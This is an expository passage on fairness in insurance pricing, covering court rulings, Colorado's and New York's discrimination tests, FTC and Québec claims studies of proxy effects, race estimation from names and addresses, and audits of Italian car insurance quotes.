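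Insurers openly used sex to set premiums. Hawaii, North Carolina and Massachusetts barred this in car insurance during the 1970s. The US Supreme Court then considered pensions in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made its female employees pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund, because women live longer on average and so draw pensions for longer.

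The court accepted the statistic but ruled against the department. It reasoned that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. An employer therefore could not make a woman pay more because of an average that might not describe her. Some objected that men would now subsidize women. The court answered that better risks always subsidize worse ones when an insurer groups them together, and that nobody thought it unlawful for healthy employees to subsidize medical cover for unhealthy ones.

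Applied generally, this reasoning would rule out almost all risk classes. Many young drivers are careful, and a high premium based on the average young driver is no more accurate for them than the pension contribution was for a woman who died early. The court could avoid this conclusion because Congress had singled out sex, race and a few other traits. The ruling therefore depends on a list of traits that people consider special and does not give a general account of fair prices.

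The rule also applies to employers. In 1983 the court extended it from contributions to benefits, so an employer's plan could not pay women smaller pensions for the same contributions. But the court had said in *Manhart* that an employer could give men and women equal sums and let them buy pensions on the open market, where insurers could still set prices by sex unless another law prohibited it. Hardy's Jane, who gets $1,500 a month less than Tom for the same million dollars, would have no claim under *Manhart* if she bought her pension that way.

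The European Union went further by regulating insurers directly. Its Gender Directive of 2004 banned the use of sex in calculating premiums and benefits, but let member states keep differences that rested on accurate data if sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organization Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from December 21, 2012. The court's main reason was that member states could have used the exception indefinitely, despite the directive's stated aim of equal treatment of men and women.

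Boonen and colleagues match the directive to *fairness through unawareness*, which a premium meets if the insurer calculates it without using the protected characteristic. They add that many EU insurers have stopped recording customers' sex. That makes it easy to show compliance, but these insurers can no longer calculate a discrimination-free premium from their own records.

In guidelines issued after the ruling, the European Commission allowed insurers to keep factors that are correlated with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. A car insurer may charge more for a large engine, for example, even though more men drive such cars, but it may not charge by the driver's height or weight. The insurer in the pool example could use territory, because living in the city adds 100 to any driver's expected loss. The guidelines leave unclear whether it may then charge 160 more in the city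 or only 100.

Lawmakers can make a ban wider or narrower than a list of traits suggests. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which restricts health insurers, defines genetic information to include family medical history, so insurers cannot replace a genetic test with questions about a customer's parents. In New South Wales, by contrast, insurers may treat customers differently because of disability if reliable actuarial or statistical data support the difference, which for an insurer with good data amounts to the standard of actuarial justification.

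### Community rating in Australia

Australia has applied community rating to private health insurance since 1953. Insurers must accept anyone who applies and may not charge people more because they are ill or have claimed often. Buying the insurance is voluntary, but chance solidarity and risk solidarity are both compulsory for those who buy it.

Australian premiums depend partly on age, although Boonen and colleagues describe them as independent of it. People who first buy hospital cover after they turn 30 pay an extra 2% for each year they waited, up to 70%. Someone who joins at 40 pays 20% more and loses the surcharge after ten years of continuous cover. Insurers may also offer discounts of up to 10% to people under 30. These rules give young people a reason to join before they expect to need treatment. Higher earners who go without hospital cover also pay extra tax.

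This pressure is needed because the price is a poor deal for many healthy people. Like Arrow's defense of flat premiums, the system depends on people joining early and staying. The age surcharge penalizes people for waiting until they know more about their health, so it makes the flat price easier to sustain, even though it breaks the rule that everyone pays the same.

Requiring each insurer to charge a single price is also not enough to share costs across the market. Suppose one insurer covers all 500 A drivers in the pool and another covers all 500 B drivers. If each charges a flat price, A drivers pay 220 and B drivers pay 380. To bring both prices to 300, the first insurer has to pay 40,000 to the second. Australian health insurers make similar transfers, called *risk equalization*, by sharing part of the cost of older members and of very expensive claims. Boonen and colleagues note that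 Ireland also has community rating, and that weak risk equalization can undermine community rating across the market.

With good risk equalization, community rating comes close to demographic parity among people who buy the same policy. Average premiums can still differ between groups if one group chooses more generous cover. The US uses a looser form of community rating for individual health insurance. Insurers may charge the oldest adults up to three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users up to 1.5 times as much as others, but they may not vary premiums by sex or health.

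### Colorado's test

Huang and Xin, in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write that regulators are shifting from banning inputs to examining effects. Colorado's SB21-169 is the clearest example. The law, which appears in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), prohibits insurers from using outside data in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. These data include credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership, education and location.

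The statute defines the use of data as unfair discrimination if three conditions are met: the data correlate with a protected trait, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and the outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. Insurers can therefore defend a disparity by pointing to costs. The legislature did not say how much correlation is reasonable, and left the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for testing each type of insurance.

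The first attempt at such a rule was for life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance released it for comment in September 2023 as *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Its tests, including the one for premiums, cover only race and ethnicity.

1. The insurer estimates the race or ethnicity of each customer from their name and address. The categories are Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
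2. It fits a regression that predicts the premium per $1,000 of cover from estimated race. It may also control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If no group's premiums differ from those of white customers at the 5% significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in twenty, the test ends.
3. If there is a significant difference, the insurer checks whether the group's premium is at least 5% above the average for all policies. If it is not, the test ends.
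4. Otherwise the insurer fits two regressions that predict the premium from all its variables, one with estimated race and one without. If the coefficient of any outside variable differs between the two, the division deems that variable unfairly discriminatory, along with any model that uses it, and the insurer has to fix the problem.

A parallel test covers decisions to accept or reject applicants, with a tolerance of five percentage points in approval rates.

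The second and third steps amount to conditional demographic parity with some tolerance. The controls serve as the legitimate factors Z and include gender and age, so the division accepts price differences that arise from those two. The last step is a version of the regression test for omitted-variable bias.

Suppose a regulator applied this test to the pool, treating group as race, and territory as outside data, with no other controls. B drivers pay 348 on average under the unaware premium, 16% above the pool average of 300, and 330 under the discrimination-free premium, 10% above it. Both exceed the 5% tolerance, so the insurer would have to go on to the last step in either case. Only prices much closer to flat would stay within the tolerance.

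The unaware premium would then pass the last step. Territory alone determines that premium, so the coefficient on territory is 160 with or without group in the regression. Adding group would lower the coefficient to 100 only if the regressions predicted claims instead of premiums.

The draft also departs from the statute, under which a disparity is unfair only if it goes beyond what losses and other costs reasonably explain. The draft test uses no data on deaths or claims, so once an outside variable's coefficient shifts, an insurer cannot justify the variable by showing that it predicts mortality among people of the same race.

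### New York's open list

New York's Department of Financial Services took a more flexible approach in a circular letter of July 11, 2024. The letter applies to all types of insurance, but only to underwriting and pricing that use outside data or artificial intelligence. According to Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), the department expects an insurer to check first for disproportionate adverse effects on similarly situated customers or on members of a protected class. If the insurer finds any, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is one, the insurer still has to search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs, and adopt any it finds. If it finds none, it repeats the search at least once a year.

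The New York Department of Financial Services lists several statistical measures and encourages insurers to use more than one. They include the ratio of favorable outcomes between groups, the difference in average outcomes relative to their spread, significance tests, and methods for finding which variables cause a disparity. According to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024), the department sets no thresholds, whereas Colorado was trying to specify suitable ones. Insurers decide what level of difference matters, given the product and how they use the data.

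That freedom matters because some of the listed measures cannot detect a proxy effect. Suppose a premium below 300 counts as a favorable outcome in the pool. Under the unaware premium, 80% of A drivers and 20% of B drivers get one, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.25. US employment regulators presume an adverse impact if such a ratio is below 0.8. The difference in average premiums is 1.5 times the standard deviation within each group. Both numbers stay the same if the insurer switches to the discrimination-free premium. The ratio does not change because country drivers still pay less than 300, and the second number does not change because the spread of premiums shrinks in proportion to the difference in averages.

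The search for a less discriminatory alternative is more demanding. An insurer charging city drivers 380 and country drivers 220 could switch to the discrimination-free premiums of 350 and 250, which would reduce the gap between the protected groups' average premiums from 96 to 60. It would collect the same total, and its typical prediction error would rise only from 896.4 to 896.9, so the switch looks like such an alternative. The insurer could reply that it would lose 30 on the average city driver and that rivals could win over its country drivers by charging 220. The main question is whether avoiding those losses is a legitimate business need, and under the letter insurers answer it first.

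Lawyers also disagree about what the department means by a proxy. The department says insurers should check whether outside data are correlated with a protected class in a way that may result in unfair discrimination. The law firm Debevoise acknowledges that some readers may take this to cover any correlated variable, but the firm reads it as covering only variables that get most of their predictive power from the correlation. It thinks a variable should pass if it still predicts risk after the insurer controls for the protected class.

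Territory would pass under the narrow reading because it still predicts risk within each group in the pool, but some of the price difference of 160 may still come from proxy effects. A rule that either permits or forbids a variable cannot deal with one that is partly a risk factor and partly a proxy.

The letter explains how the department interprets existing New York statutes and what it expects when it examines an insurer. It does not change the law. Insurers need to test only for traits that they can determine from data they already have or can reasonably infer. They do not have to collect new information about customers, a requirement that would have been awkward because New York has discouraged insurers from asking about race since 1964.

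### Objections from insurers and replies from consumer groups

Part of the dispute is whether proxy discrimination requires intent. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents home, car and business insurers, holds that it does, according to Chibanda. The National Council of Insurance Legislators took the same view in a draft definition in 2021. On this view, an insurer discriminates by proxy only if it uses a neutral factor to disguise worse treatment of a group. The insurer in the pool would not be discriminating by proxy when it charges 380 and 220, because it did not intend to charge by group.

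The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, says that proxy discrimination can be unintentional. In 2021 it described the problem as unnecessary and disproportionate outcomes for protected classes, and gave the example of a variable that stops predicting risk once race is in the model. An analyst can test for such outcomes with data, whereas an insurer's motives are hard to prove. A driver who pays 60 extra because of a neighborhood's racial mix pays it whatever the insurer intended. But the group's example is an extreme case, and it gives no guidance on a variable that loses only part of its predictive power.

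When Colorado's legislature was considering SB21-169, consumer and civil rights groups argued for testing. Robert Hunter, the Consumer Federation of America's insurance director, said in the federation's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Urge Colorado Legislators to Take Action* that the bill would root out "systemic biases" in the market. The federation also stressed that insurers would have the chance to show that their data and models do not discriminate unfairly. This reasonably answers the fear that the law would ban useful data outright, but it makes the design of the test very important.

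Life insurers objected to the details from the start. Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade body, called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" (Morelli, *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*). He was responding to a February 2023 draft on how insurers should govern their use of data, which came before the draft test.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, supported the aim of preventing unfair discrimination but raised a technical problem with the test. It warned the commissioner that adding variables to a regression often changes the existing coefficients. This is a serious objection to the last step, where any change, however small, counts against a variable. The academy offered to help find a threshold but did not propose one.

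It also pointed out that statistical significance depends on sample size. With enough policies, even a trivial difference becomes significant. The 5% tolerance deals with that problem because a trivial difference will not exceed it. The tolerance does not help when an insurer has few policies, since the test may then miss a large difference and end at the second step.

The academy also complained that the controls left out health history. A group with more diabetes would pay more for life insurance on average, and the early steps would flag the difference even if insurers treated everyone with diabetes alike. The division could answer that insurers include medical factors in the last step, so the omission would lead to more testing but not automatically to a finding of discrimination. The academy's criticism of the policy categories was stronger. Under the draft, an insurer would compare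 fully underwritten whole-life policies with small policies meant to pay for funerals, although the two differ in price and in their buyers' expected mortality.

The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of the test on June 17, 2024. According to comments by the American Academy of Actuaries (2024), insurers could choose how to infer race, and could use several methods to see whether the results changed. They would begin with a screening test of their models' outcomes, then look for the variables that contributed to any disparity and correct them. The academy welcomed the flexibility and suggested that only variables that contributed "materially" should count. It also doubted that a regression was the right starting point, because many companies sell too few life policies in Colorado to get a statistically significant result.

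After a public meeting that September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who thought premiums were generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because they depend on many things besides the models. That is a good reason to test a model's output if the purpose is to find a fault in the model. But customers pay the premium, and insurers that test only the output will miss any disparity created by a loading they add later.

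### The rules in December 2026

In August 2023, Colorado adopted requirements for how life insurers govern data and models. According to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025), the state amended them on August 20, 2025 to cover private car insurance and health benefit plans as well, with effect from October 15. Insurers that use outside data must have documented procedures for finding out whether that use leads to unfair discrimination by race. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, explain that insurers must correct any such discrimination found by quantitative testing.

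Colorado had still not adopted a quantitative test by the summer of 2026. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that on June 10 the division reissued guidance telling life, car and health insurers that they did not have to describe such tests in their annual reports until the division adopted testing standards. Their other duties remained, so five years after the legislature passed SB21-169, insurers had to have a system for detecting unfair discrimination, but the state had not told them how to measure it. The public will see little of what insurers find, because the statute makes most of the material they submit confidential.

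Most other states that have acted rely on a model bulletin about artificial intelligence, which the NAIC adopted on December 4, 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written program to ensure that their systems comply with existing law, and regulators may request the records it lists. The NAIC (2026) lists Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut and Delaware among the states that had adopted it by May 1, 2026. The bulletin does not create a new definition of a fair price, so a state with a cost standard keeps that standard after adopting it.

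The NAIC has also developed a tool to help regulators examine insurers' systems. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* describes plans to test it in 2026 despite resistance from insurers. Regulators can choose whether to use the tool in their examinations.

Connecticut may go beyond the model bulletin. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) announced its version in February 2024, with guidelines for how insurers develop, buy and use AI systems. On December 4, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported a proposal, not yet in force, that would require insurers to keep testing their AI systems and to have a way to stop them from taking unauthorized actions.

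In the European Union, the ban on pricing by sex applies to every insurer, whatever method it uses. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which it classes as high-risk. The duties include examining training data for possible bias, keeping technical records and providing for human oversight, but they do not limit price differences between groups. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties until December 2, 2027.

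Car and home insurance fall outside that high-risk category. In an August 2025 opinion covering such uses, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, asked insurers to manage their AI systems in proportion to the risks, including by trying to reduce bias in their data and by monitoring outcomes. In a 2023 statement, EIOPA also criticized insurers that repeatedly raise prices at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. That criticism concerns what people of equal risk pay, and it applies even if every group has the same average premium.

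British law combines several of the standards. Under the Equality Act 2010, insurers may take age and disability into account if they rely on relevant information about risk, but they have not been allowed to price new contracts by sex since December 2012. The act has no similar exception for race. It also prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. If group were race, a B driver in the city could argue that pricing by territory puts B drivers at a disadvantage. The insurer would probably reply that matching prices to risk is a legitimate aim. A court would then consider whether charging 160 more in the city is proportionate when 100 would reflect the effect of territory alone.

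The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British insurers treat customers, also requires insurance products to offer fair value, meaning a reasonable relationship between the price and the benefits. Since 2022 it has banned insurers from charging customers who renew home or car insurance more than equivalent new customers. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether any groups get worse outcomes than others.

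The fair value standard most closely resembles a comparison of loss ratios, although the authority does not require these to be equal. An insurer charging the unaware premium in the pool could argue that both groups receive reasonable value, even with loss ratios of 87% and 109%. A driver in group B who objects to the group's higher average premium would have a stronger case under the Equality Act, where the insurer has to justify that disadvantage.

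## What claims data and insurers' portfolios show

Disputes about a rating factor are often partly about facts, such as whether the factor predicts claims and how much of its effect comes from its association with a protected group. To establish these facts, researchers need individual claims records that include each person's group. Côté and colleagues say that empirical studies of fairness in insurance are still scarce. A large early study examined credit history and race.

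### Credit scores and race in the United States

US car insurers began using *credit-based insurance scores* in the mid-1990s. These scores summarize information such as a person's late payments, debts and recent credit applications, and insurers use them to predict claims. Critics said the scores made members of minority groups pay more. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out whether the scores were a proxy for race.

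The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) covers policies from July 2000 to June 2001, so its description of the market is out of date, but its method is still useful. Five insurers, which together had 27% of the market, supplied records of 1.4 million policies. The FTC added credit scores, earlier claims and neighborhood income, and for part of the sample it obtained race and ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration.

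It then sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score. Insurers paid nearly twice as much per car for damage to other people's property in the lowest-scoring group as in the highest, and still 1.7 times as much after allowing for age, driving record and other standard factors. People with low scores made more claims, but their claims were about the same size as other people's, except for theft and similar losses. Even in the lowest group, 100 cars produced only 12 collision claims a year, so a score is little help in predicting whether any one driver will make a claim.

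The FTC could not explain the link between credit scores and claims. Cautious people might both pay their bills on time and drive carefully. Money worries might distract drivers, and people with low scores might drive more or spend less on maintenance. The FTC had the data to test only the maintenance explanation. If that were the main cause, the link should be much weaker for new cars. But drivers with scores in the lowest tenth cost insurers 1.68 times as much as those in the highest tenth when their cars were new, and 1.81 times as much when their cars were old.

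The median score was at the 23rd percentile of all scores for Black drivers, the 32nd for Hispanic drivers, the 52nd for Asian drivers and the 54th for white drivers. Adjusting for neighborhood income, age and sex raised the medians for Black and Hispanic drivers only to the 27th and 37th percentiles. Because of these differences, adding scores to a model of claims raised the average predicted cost of Black drivers by 10% and of Hispanic drivers by 4.2%.

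To see how much of this was a proxy effect, the FTC refitted the model with race, ethnicity and neighborhood income included, then predicted costs using the new, slightly weaker effects of the scores. The scores now raised predicted costs by 8.9% for Black drivers, down from 10%, and by 3.5% for Hispanic drivers, down from 4.2%. By this measure, the proxy effect was 1.1 percentage points for Black drivers and 0.7 for Hispanic drivers. Scores also predicted claims within racial groups, which they would not do if they worked only by revealing race, though the evidence was weak for Asian drivers, the smallest group.

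The results differ by type of cover. For damage to other people's property, Black and white drivers cost insurers about the same, and the FTC found no proxy effect. For theft and other losses not caused by collisions, including race in the model reduced the cost ratio between the lowest and highest tenths from 1.95 to 1.74. The FTC distrusted this result because its measure of local risk came from property damage claims, which are a poor guide to where thieves steal cars, so the effect of race may have reflected where drivers lived.

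Even if the proxy effect is small, people can disagree about whether the scores are fair. Those concerned with average premiums will look at the full 10%, and those concerned with value for money will look at the loss ratios, which the FTC gives in a footnote. Across the four main types of cover, insurers paid out 62% of white drivers' premiums in claims, 67% of Asian drivers', 80% of Black drivers' and 81% of Hispanic drivers', so white drivers got the worst value for money by this measure. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims well with smaller racial gaps. One attempt used only white customers' records.

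Critics mainly objected to the data. The records came from an earlier study that insurance trade associations had commissioned, and some insurers in that study refused to share theirs with the FTC. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that four consumer and housing groups compared this to studying the effects of smoking with data chosen by tobacco companies. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), critics added that insurers could price by hair color if they did not have to explain why a factor predicts claims. A pure cost standard would allow this if hair color did predict claims. State regulators joined the criticism at a congressional hearing that October, according to Insurance Journal's *Striking a balance on the debate over the use of credit-based insurance* (2007).

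The complaint about the data is reasonable, but some evidence suggests that the data were not seriously distorted. The FTC checked the insurers' figures against a separate industry database of claims and found a broadly similar pattern for the same year, though a weaker one for collision claims in the following six months. This check would expose misreported claims but not an unrepresentative choice of companies. The FTC also describes a study by the Texas insurance regulator, published in 2004 and 2005, which used data from six large insurers and likewise found that scores predicted claims and that Black and Hispanic drivers tended to have lower scores.

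Later work on ethnicity also found a small overall effect. Lindholm and colleagues' measure of proxy discrimination was close to zero in a real motor portfolio. But this result and the FTC's are averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people.

### A Québec insurer's portfolio

Côté and colleagues looked for those people. They treated a low credit score as the sensitive trait and asked how far other variables stand in for it, whereas the FTC had asked whether credit scores stand in for race. Credit scores are associated with race, gender and income, and this insurer had them on file.

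About 40% of the 768,000 vehicles in the sample belonged to the low-score group. The researchers and the insurer's actuaries chose the 16 permitted variables, which described the driver, the vehicle and the area, from more than 30 candidates. The researchers fitted the premiums with *gradient boosting*, a machine learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained one model on claims to get the best-estimate premium, and a second to approximate that premium without the credit score, which gave the unaware premium. They derived the other three benchmarks from the best-estimate premium.

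They compared the two credit groups using the *Wasserstein distance*. For premiums, this is the average gap between people at the same rank when each group is ordered from lowest premium to highest. For loss ratios, they split the data into 100 random subsamples so that each group had a range of values to compare.

| Premium | Distance between the groups' premiums | Distance between the groups' loss ratios |
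|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $117 | 0.04 |
| Unaware | $63 | 0.28 |
| Discrimination-free | $50 | 0.34 |
| Hyperaware | $50 | 0.39 |
| Corrective | $1 | 0.60 |

As in the pool of 1,000 drivers, the gap in loss ratios widens as the gap in premiums narrows. In Québec, deleting the credit score removes $54 of the original $117 premium gap, and removing the proxy effect takes away another $13. The other $50, over 40% of the original gap, would remain even if a regulator eliminated every proxy effect, because low-score drivers more often have permitted characteristics, such as little driving experience, that predict higher claims at any credit score. Only the corrective premium, which uses the credit score directly, closes the premium gap.

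When an insurer deletes the credit score, the proxy effect leaves most drivers paying slightly less than the discrimination-free premium but could overprice a vulnerable minority by 15% to 30%. Côté and colleagues used a decision tree to find the people most affected. The worst-hit segment is the 1.6% of vehicles whose main drivers have less than three years' experience and no property insurance. These drivers pay about $70 a year too much, in a segment where claims average $540. Drivers in the most favored segment, who have at least 30 years' experience and property insurance, save about $16.

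"Too much" here means more than the discrimination-free premium. The unaware premium in the worst-hit segment averages $536, almost exactly what its drivers cost the insurer, so a defender of actuarial fairness would see no overcharge for the segment as a whole. But the 18% of these drivers who have good credit scores also pay about $63 more than the discrimination-free premium, because they resemble people with bad credit. They are in the same position as A drivers who live in the city.

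Averages don't show how much the proxy effect changes individual drivers' premiums. Across the whole portfolio, it adds only about $8 to the average premium for low-score drivers and takes about $5 off the average for everyone else. The FTC reported averages for entire racial groups, so the effect on some drivers could be much larger than its 1.1 points.

Côté and colleagues also tested a modified version of the insurer's own price. To protect confidential information, they reconstructed it from the available variables, rescaled it to match average claims and made further changes, so their results cannot show whether the insurer's real tariff was fair. The modified price still illustrates the conflict seen in the FTC's loss ratios. Low-score drivers pay $255 on average and the others $153, yet the low-score group's claims come to 102% of its premiums, compared with 87% for the others.

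The researchers did not estimate the uncertainty in their benchmark premiums. The 15% to 30% range comes from one set of fitted models for one insurer, and a different method might give a different range.

### Uneven enforcement and reporting

In Québec, the number of traffic violations on a driver's record helps identify the segments that the proxy effect affects most. That number depends on police enforcement as well as on driving, and Côté and colleagues note that uneven enforcement may raise the premiums of vulnerable groups even further.

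Suppose that groups A and B have the same number of drivers and that half of each group speeds. Speeders cost the insurer 400, and other drivers cost 200. The police ticket 20% of the speeders in group A and 40% of those in group B. An insurer that knows only about tickets charges 400 to drivers who have one and about 282 to everyone else. Each price equals the average cost of the drivers who pay it. Both groups cost 300 per driver, but B drivers pay 306 on average and A drivers pay 294. The discrimination-free premium leaves almost the same gap, because a ticket predicts higher costs in both groups.

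An analyst who knows each driver's group can detect this problem from claims. Among drivers without a ticket, who all pay 282, those in group A cost 289 and those in group B cost 275. Bias in the claims records is much harder to find. For example, the Québec data cover accidents that were the driver's fault. If the people who assign fault blamed one group more readily, that group's recorded costs would rise, and all the benchmark premiums would be calculated as if the increase were real.

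The number of claims also depends on how readily drivers file them. The FTC suggests that drivers who are short of money may claim for minor damage that others would pay for themselves. An insurer has to pay those extra claims, so actuarial fairness allows it to charge for them. But they are not evidence of worse driving, so they don't support the defense of risk-based prices as a reward for care.

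### Drivers who are missing from the data

An insurer has claims data only for people who applied, were accepted and agreed to its price. Suppose that 100 A drivers and 100 B drivers apply, and that half of each group is careless. Careless drivers cost the insurer 400 each and careful ones 200. The insurer's agents accept all the A drivers but turn away half of the careless B drivers. The remaining B drivers cost 267 on average and the A drivers 300, so B drivers look like better risks even though the two groups of applicants were equally risky. If a rival instead attracted the careful B drivers, B drivers would look like worse risks.

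The FTC's database had gaps of this kind. It left out the state-run plans for drivers no other insurer would cover, which made up less than 2% of the market, and two of the five companies left out their high-risk subsidiaries. It also lacked data on race for most customers without a usable credit file. The FTC estimated from census data that insurers could find no credit report for 9.7% of Black consumers and 7.8% of white consumers. These gaps are probably too small to reverse the main findings, but they exclude some of the people most likely to have trouble getting affordable cover.

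Côté and colleagues assume that their portfolio has no selection bias. They warn that fairness within one insurer's portfolio may conflict with fairness across the market, which a single company's data cannot reveal.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The FTC and the Texas regulator could use government records of race. Insurers seldom can, so they have to estimate it, as Colorado's draft test would require. The usual method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. It starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, usually from census tables, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

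P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′), summing over all groups r′.

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g.

Suppose that 60% of people in the pool with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 20% of A drivers and 80% of B drivers live in the city. For a driver with that surname who lives in the city, multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B. Dividing 0.32 by the total of 0.44 gives a 73% chance that the driver belongs to B. For a driver with the same surname who lives in the countryside, the chance is 14%.

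A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names. If the city driver's first name is three times as common in A as in B, the figure for A rises to 0.36, and the chance that the driver belongs to B falls to 47%. An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely group would then put this driver in A.

These multiplications are valid only if surname, first name and address are unrelated within each group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that relatives with the same surname may live near each other. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) adds that broad racial categories can break the assumption. For instance, Chinese and Indian Americans both count as Asian but tend to have different surnames and may live in different neighborhoods. The census also undercounts minority groups.

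Errors in inferring race matter less for totals than for individuals. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) finds that errors in the estimated size of each group are often small across a whole state. *STRATA* (2025), however, reports an error rate of 15.1% for individual voters in Florida and notes that BISG often classifies members of minorities in affluent neighborhoods as white.

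Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. It classified 81% of them correctly. But it classified 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters (32%) as white, and 82,036 white voters as Black. Those white voters made up 22% of everyone it classified as Black.

The researchers then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By reported race, Black voters' premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white voters'. Mislabeling by itself would shrink that gap, because each labeled group includes some people of the other race. If everyone paid exactly the average for their reported race, the gap between the labeled groups would be only $1.71 a month.

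When Xin and colleagues used the actual premiums, however, the gap between the labeled groups was $3.42, larger than the true gap. Because the method uses addresses, its errors tend to put people in whichever group predominates in their area. The labels therefore partly measure where people live, and premiums vary by area too. After controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by estimated race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

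How accurately a method labels drivers is a poor guide to the error it will cause in the measured gap between groups. In the pool, B drivers pay 96 more than A drivers on average under the unaware premium. If an analyst mislabels a random 20% of drivers in each group, the measured gap is 58. If the analyst instead labels every city driver B and every country driver A, 20% of the labels are again wrong, but the measured gap is 160.

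The North Carolina data may exaggerate the problem, because premiums in them vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. An insurer's real premiums also depend on factors such as the car and the driving record, which are less closely tied to an address. Still, using estimated race could make a gap look either smaller or larger than it is. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describes this problem as a bias in the measured gap, so a larger sample would not remove it.

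Xin and colleagues recommend treating results based on estimated race as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to methods that calculate the full range of gaps compatible with the available data. A range shows uncertainty that a single figure hides, but if it runs from no gap to a large one, a regulator still cannot tell whether an insurer should change its prices. A trusted third party that holds people's reported race could give a clearer answer if enough customers agree to report it.

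## What audits of quoted prices show

Anyone can ask an insurer for a price, so researchers who cannot see claims records can still run an *audit*. They invent a driver, send the details to an insurer or a comparison website, and record the quote. Then they change one detail and ask again. If nothing else has changed, any difference in price is due to that detail.

An auditor testing the insurer that charges the unaware premium in the pool of 1,000 drivers would find that an A driver and a B driver at the same address get the same quote, so the insurer does not price by group directly. Moving either driver from the country to the city would raise the quote by 160, but the auditor could not tell how much of that increase is a proxy effect.

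### Changing the driver

Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, tested whether sex and birthplace affect quotes. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they entered about 2,000 invented driver profiles into a popular Italian comparison website in 2020 and collected quotes from nine companies. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Fabris and colleagues also requested some quotes directly from one company's website, where sex and birthplace also affected prices, so the comparison site was not the only cause.

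The insurer Genertel denied using birthplace, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*. Its spokesperson said that invented profiles match nothing in the databases, which can change the price. But the driver born in Milan was invented too, so this does not explain why the two quotes differ.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 profiles, one for every combination of the details they varied. They also sent some identical requests twice. In 98% of those pairs the quotes were within €5 of each other, so prices hardly drifted during the test. These are the differences when only one detail changes:

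| Change to the profile | Cheapest quote, median | Average of five cheapest, median | Average of five cheapest, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | €0 | €0 | €4 |
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | €8 | €2 | €4 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | €29 | €113 | €128 |
| Born in China instead of Milan | €103 | €128 | €200 |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | €125 | €252 | €371 |
| No qualification instead of a master's degree | €0 | €99 | €236 |
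| Living in Naples instead of Milan | €147 | €278 | €657 |

The zeros for sex are misleading because sometimes the woman paid more and sometimes the man did, so the differences mostly cancel out. In 22% of the pairs that differed only by sex, the average of the five cheapest quotes differed by more than €5, compared with 2% of the identical pairs. Under the EU ban on pricing by sex, charging one woman less than a man does not justify charging another woman more.

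Part of the gap in the five cheapest quotes may come from missing offers. One company quoted less often for drivers born in Morocco, and losing a cheap offer raises the average even if no company charges more. Even a driver who always takes the cheapest quote would typically pay €125 more for being born in Morocco.

An insurer might have claims data showing that drivers born in Morocco cost more to insure. That would be a defense under a cost standard, but not under a ban on using the trait. Rondina and colleagues cite an EU directive against surcharges based on nationality, which differs from birthplace, since someone born in Morocco may be an Italian citizen. The audit shows whether birthplace affects the price, but a court would have to decide whether the law forbids it.

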